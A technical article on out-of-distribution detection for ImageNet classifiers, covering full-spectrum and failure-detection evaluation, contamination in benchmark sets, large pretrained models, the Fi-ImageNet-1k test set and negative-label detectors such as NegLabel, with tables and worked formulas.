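Full-spectrum testing accounts for covariate shift by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution test set. In OpenOOD v1.5, this lowers near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by more than ten points for most detectors, and the MSP's AUROC falls from 76.0% to 60.8%.

Because AUROC is an average over pairs of images, the full-spectrum result is a weighted average of the results for ordinary and shifted known images. If half of the known images are shifted, the MSP's AUROC for the shifted half alone is

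$$2 \times 60.8 - 76.0 = 45.6\%$$

which is slightly worse than guessing. The same calculation for MOS, which lost the least, gives about 59%. So the MSP would more often than not rank an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph above a familiar object in a strange one.

Yang and colleagues tested this directly, with only shifted images as the known set and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown set. When the known images came from ImageNet-R, the MSP scored 48.0%, ViM 35.9% and ReAct 35.0%. When they were sketches of all 1,000 classes, the MSP scored 46.4% and ViM 31.8%. All nine detectors scored below 50% in both tests, and none beat the MSP.

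### When rejecting a known class is useful

A good argument against the full-spectrum rule is that a classifier trained on photographs is likely to mislabel some sketches and badly blurred pictures. If the detector's purpose is to prevent mistakes, it should reject those images even though their classes are known.

Yang and colleagues describe several recent papers that take this view and define the task as failure detection. Under that definition, the detector should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly. Every image of an unknown class counts as a failure, because the classifier has no correct label for it. Rabinowitz and colleagues make a similar argument about their detector, COSTARR, which tends to reject known images that the classifier has mislabeled. They suggest that this apparent limitation may be helpful, since a wrong label would probably cause errors later.

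This argument justifies rejecting images that the classifier gets wrong, but not all images that look unusual. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured how many images from known classes it also rejected even though the classifier had labelled them correctly. The table gives these as percentages of all correctly labelled images from known classes.

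| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| MaxLogit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy score | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

ViM rejects only slightly more ordinary photographs than the MSP does, but it rejects 85% of the corrupted photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so these rejections can't be justified as preventing mistakes.

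Judging detectors by failure detection also favours the MSP. With ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, it scored 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for MaxLogit and 82.5% for ViM. This is a little surprising, because MaxLogit beat the MSP on the same images when the task was to find new classes. The explanation lies in the known images that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier labels a fraction $a$ of the known images correctly, then

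$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first term compares correctly labelled known images with unknown ones, and the second does the same for incorrectly labelled known images. With $a = 0.76$, about the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues' figures give

$$\text{MSP: } 0.76 \times 86.9 + 0.24 \times 54.7 \approx 79.2 \qquad \text{MaxLogit: } 0.76 \times 86.3 + 0.24 \times 61.8 \approx 80.4$$

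MaxLogit is slightly worse at separating correctly labelled images from unknown ones. Its whole advantage comes from giving higher scores to images of known classes that the classifier has mislabelled. This helps someone searching a photo collection for new kinds of object, because a mislabelled dog is not a new kind of object. But it also lets more wrong answers through, which is a problem for someone relying on the classifier's answers.

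The detector SCALE did worse than the MSP when Rabinowitz and colleagues gave credit for a known image only if the detector accepted it and the classifier labelled it correctly. With NINCO as the unknown set and a ResNet-50 as the classifier, the MSP scored 0.664, SCALE 0.499 and COSTARR 0.699 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new measure may not be the only reason for SCALE's low score, because SCALE may not suit the way this ResNet-50 was trained. SCALE did well in earlier tests on a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy, but this one must be a different model, since COSTARR's score of 0.773 on iNaturalist requires the classifier to label at least 77.3% of known images correctly.

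### Which faults of SVHN and LSUN return?

Overlapping classes are a bigger problem with ImageNet than they were with CIFAR. SVHN had none, and LSUN's overlap was serious only with CIFAR-100, where it affected about a quarter of the images. In four of the ImageNet test sets, it affects more than 40% of the images, partly because common parts of a scene, such as plates and poles, are now known classes.

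The ImageNet tests keep the photographs large, so they have no problem comparable to the crude resizing that made many LSUN images easy to detect. Differences in source are still a problem, because the plants, textures and much of NINCO come from collections that have little to do with ImageNet. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD largely avoid this, though SSB-hard is heavily contaminated.

It is less clear whether simple image statistics can separate the ImageNet sets as easily as they separate SVHN from CIFAR-10. The experiment with untrained networks is reassuring for ImageNet-OOD, but Yang and colleagues did not run it on iNaturalist or Textures. Those two sets count toward OpenOOD's far-OOD score, where ASH and ViM have some of their largest leads over the MSP.

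The faults can also shift scores in opposite directions on the same test set. Contamination limits even a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 87% on the full Textures set, while ViM's tendency to flag texture-like pictures probably raises its score there. Readers can't tell from a single score how much each effect contributes.

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD complement each other, since NINCO has the animals that ImageNet-OOD lacks and ImageNet-OOD has ten times as many classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists both among its datasets, along with ImageNet-O, where about a fifth of the images show a known class.

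## Do large pretrained models solve the ImageNet tests?

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much pretraining helps on a hard CIFAR test, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown. The best earlier AUROC was about 85%. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 96% with the Mahalanobis distance. The MSP on the same network scored 92%, so more of the gain came from the network than from the detector.

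Pretraining on ImageNet-21K was not enough by itself. A ResNet pretrained on the same data scored 82%. A much larger ResNet scored 90%, even though it classified CIFAR-100 images about as accurately as the transformer.

Fort and colleagues also took the test themselves in the opposite direction, picking the CIFAR-10 images out of a mixture. They scored an AUROC of 96%, and the transformer scored 98.5%. The comparison favours the transformer because AUROC depends on how well the images are ranked, and a person who clicks yes or no can't rank the doubtful ones.

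With CIFAR-100 as the known data, some of the network's worst apparent mistakes were due to wrong labels in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images it scored as most familiar included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept them.

### Had the network already seen the unknown classes?

ImageNet-21K contains labelled pictures of dogs, cats, trucks and airliners, so the transformer had learned about most of the CIFAR-10 classes that the test treated as unknown. A critic can fairly object that it was recognizing classes it had already learned rather than detecting unfamiliar ones.

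Fort and colleagues tested how much the pretraining labels matter. They fine-tuned one transformer pretrained without labels and another pretrained with them, stopping the second one's fine-tuning early so that both classified about 89% of known images correctly. With the Mahalanobis distance, the transformer pretrained without labels scored 88.8% and the other scored 93.1%, so labels added about four points. The one without labels still beat the earlier record with this method, but not with MSP, which scored 81.3%. However, it had probably seen pictures of dogs and trucks too, even though they weren't labeled.

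Their test on bacterial DNA comes closer to removing the overlap. The known classes were ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown test classes were 60 kinds discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences that included none of the test classes. The Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an older network without pretraining. Overlap with the test classes can't explain this gain, but the two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not account for all of it.

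Another reply accepts the overlap and defines "unknown" by class, so an image is unknown if its class is not among the classifier's possible answers, even if the network saw such images in earlier training. Zhang and colleagues in effect take this view in OpenOOD v1.5, where they generally train classifiers only on the known data but exempt large pretrained models from this rule.

High scores on objects familiar from pretraining but outside the label list are good enough for an app that covers 500 bird species and should reject other known species. They are much weaker evidence of how the app would treat a bird that nobody has yet described, because no pretraining collection has labelled pictures of it.

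### CLIP and DINOv2 on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers built on vision transformers of the same size. The first was trained on ImageNet's labels in the usual way. The second was CLIP, which was given only the class names and had no ImageNet training. The third was DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. They kept its features fixed and trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet's labels. They used the detectors MSP and MaxLogit, which work with all three classifiers.

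CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on the far-OOD sets in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in every comparison and labelled the known images more accurately. Zhang and colleagues considered it too early to judge CLIP, because most detectors were incompatible with it. The three networks were also trained on very different amounts of data, so the comparison can't show which training method is best.

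### Unknown images inside ImageNet

The ImageNet tests described so far take their unknown images from outside ImageNet-1K. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a September 2026 preprint, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues found unknown images among the 50,000 validation images that these tests use as known data. One image labelled "weasel" shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel. ImageNet-1K has no tayra class, so the label is wrong and the image is out-of-distribution.

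They started from ReImageNet, a relabelling of the whole validation set described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators worked through related classes in groups, revised unclear class definitions and drew a box around each known object that stood out at first sight. Computer models suggested boxes and labels. Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show more than one known class, and 3.8% show none. In earlier work on 625 of the classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the same group put the share of images with no known class at about 5%.

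Rozumnyi and colleagues took the 2,597 images that ReImageNet had assigned to no class. This is 5.2% of the set, more than the 3.8% above, because it includes images marked only "uncertain". The annotators saw five kinds of evidence for each image:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4;
- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original label;
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
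- the known classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen instead of the original label.

They then judged the images in three stages:

1. Two annotators independently call the image unknown, known or ambiguous. To call it unknown, they must name the object and find no known object anywhere in the picture.
2. If they agree, the verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a third annotator joins them for a joint review. Unless all three agree, the image counts as ambiguous.

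The table gives the number of images that received each verdict.

| ReImageNet's note | Unknown | Known | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row shows how hard this work is. Trained annotators had said that these 474 images belonged to no known class, but the second team found a known object in 42% of them. Part of the disagreement may come from ReImageNet's rule of ignoring objects that didn't stand out.

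The 655 unknown images form the new test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They show 522 different things, and 58% of the images are of animals. In 358 images, the object is a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Other labels are further off, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky. The unknown images went through the same collection process as the known ones, so a detector is unlikely to succeed by recognizing the source.

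These images also contaminate the known set in other ImageNet tests, but only slightly, because they make up 1.3% of the validation set. A perfect detector that ranked them with the unknown images would lose about 0.7 points of AUROC, far less than it loses because of the known objects in SSB-hard or Places.

### How the classifiers did

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. The table shows FPR95 in per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight. EVA02-L was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, then trained on ImageNet-21K and finally on ImageNet-1K. Each figure is from the detector that did best on that set. The last column uses the samples from which Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects.

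| Unknown images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 16.9 | – |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 18.8 | – |
| Textures | 33.7 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| Places | 64.9 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| SSB-hard | 73.1 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Species | 63.7 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| IN1k-OOD | 63.7 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 65.0 | – |

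EVA02-L has nearly solved the plant set and OpenImage-O, and it wrongly accepts fewer than a third as many NINCO images as ResNet-50 does. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have an advantage on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, because the unknown classes in those two sets come from ImageNet-21K.

The Places result is too good. Known objects appear in 59.5% of its images, which should keep even a perfect detector's FPR95 at about 56.5%. EVA02-L's 25.3% is less than half of that. Since no detector accepted less than 9.2% of the cleaned sample, the share of contaminated images accepted can be at most about

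$$\frac{25.3 - 0.405 \times 9.2}{0.595} \approx 36\%$$

Many of the known objects are probably small or in the background, and so easy to miss. The detector may also respond to the general look of scene photographs. Either way, a low FPR95 on Places comes partly from rejecting images that show known classes.

Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest set for all eight classifiers by FPR95. The lowest FPR95 on it, 64.4%, came from DINOv3-7B, a self-supervised network with more than twenty times as many parameters as EVA02-L. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested another 22 classifiers, and none had a lower FPR95. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 in all seven pairs of networks with and without it, but by only 4.7 points on average.

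Changing the detector doesn't help much either. With EVA02-L, the MSP has an FPR95 of 70.5%, and Mahalanobis++, the version with scaled features, has 65.0%. On ResNet-50, ASH and SCALE are slightly worse than the MSP, despite their large leads on OpenOOD's far sets.

### Detection with negative labels

A vision-language model such as CLIP can compare an image with any words, so a user can give it names for things outside the known classes. In a 2021 test by Fort and colleagues, CLIP distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 69.5% when given only the CIFAR-100 class names. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised the AUROC to 94.7%. For SVHN, adding the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%.

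In practice, nobody has a list of the unknown classes. A detector called NegLabel therefore uses a large pool of other words, called negative labels. The model turns the image $x$ and each label $t$ into vectors of length one, $h(x)$ and $t$, and measures their similarity as

$$a(x,t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{h(x)^\top t}{0.01}\right)$$

Let $A_{\text{known}}(x)$ be the sum of these values over all the known class names, and $A_{\text{neg}}(x)$ the sum over all the negative labels. The score is the known names' part of the total:

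$$s(x) = \frac{A_{\text{known}}(x)}{A_{\text{known}}(x) + A_{\text{neg}}(x)}$$

Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity $h(x)^\top t$ of 0.30 with "weasel" and 0.25 with the only other known name. The MSP is 0.99, so the image looks known. If "tayra" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.32, its weight is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that of "weasel", and the score falls to 0.12. If the only negative label is "cloud", at 0.15, the score stays at almost 1.00. The method therefore depends on the negative labels including the right word or one close to it.

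Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several vocabularies on eight vision-language models. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent. EOE, in the second row, adds a penalty term to the formula.

| Negative labels | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 79.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 41.8 |
| EOE: 500 categories from a language model | 70.2 | 46.8 | 60.0 | 29.8 |
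| 5,000 WordNet words | 74.6 | 44.9 | 66.3 | 1.2 |
| About 19,600 look-alikes from GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 50.4 | 55.5 | 40.4 |
| WordNet words and look-alikes | 58.8 | 40.7 | 53.6 | 5.2 |
| True names of the unknown classes | 13.8 | 5.3 | 17.0 | – |

The WordNet method keeps the words least similar to the known class names. This works extremely well on plants, presumably because the pool includes many plant names, but it tends to leave out close relatives of the known classes, such as the tayra. GPT-5.4 produced the look-alike list by naming 20 things that people could easily confuse with each known class. That list is the best usable one on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but it barely helps on plants. So choosing a vocabulary means guessing what kind of unknown image will arrive.

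The bottom row is an oracle, which no user could have. It shows that the models can usually tell a tayra from a weasel when given both names. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary is the bottleneck, since the image vectors already hold enough information. This holds for things that people can name, but they left out the 980 ambiguous images, many of which show something that the annotators couldn't identify even with a search engine and GPT-5.4. A list of names would probably help less with those, and it can't include a species that has no name.

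GPT-5.4 described the images for the annotators and also wrote the look-alike list. Images it could name may therefore have been more likely both to enter the test set and to have a matching negative label. This could make the 58.6% somewhat optimistic.

### How much weight can 655 images bear?

The small number of images matters less than one might expect. If the true FPR95 is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent images, the standard error is

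$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error of a percentage measured on 655 images is at most 1.95 points, which gives a 95% margin of less than four points. For EVA02-L, the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the next hardest set is 16.8 points, well outside that margin. But the top two detectors on each classifier are less than three points apart, so the set can't be used to tell reliably which is better.

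The gap depends partly on the choice of detector and metric. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of 21 detectors for each set, which a user couldn't do. This makes every set look easier than it would be in practice, so it can't explain the high FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. But with relative Mahalanobis++ as the detector for every set, the gap shrinks to 12.0 points. By AUROC, EVA02-L does slightly better on Fi-ImageNet-1k (84.2%) than on IN1k-OOD (83.3%).

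A more serious limit is that the set contains only images that people accepted as examples of the wrong class when ImageNet was made. These images have already fooled people, much as those in ImageNet-O had fooled a ResNet-50. An FPR95 of 65% therefore measures performance on unusually deceptive images, not on the unknown photographs a user might send.

The classifiers may also have learned some of the same errors, because ReImageNet corrected the labels only in ImageNet's validation set. If some tayras in the training set are labelled "weasel", a classifier that accepts a tayra is doing what it was trained to do. This can't be the whole explanation, because vision-language models that never trained on ImageNet's labels also accept most of these images when given only the known class names.
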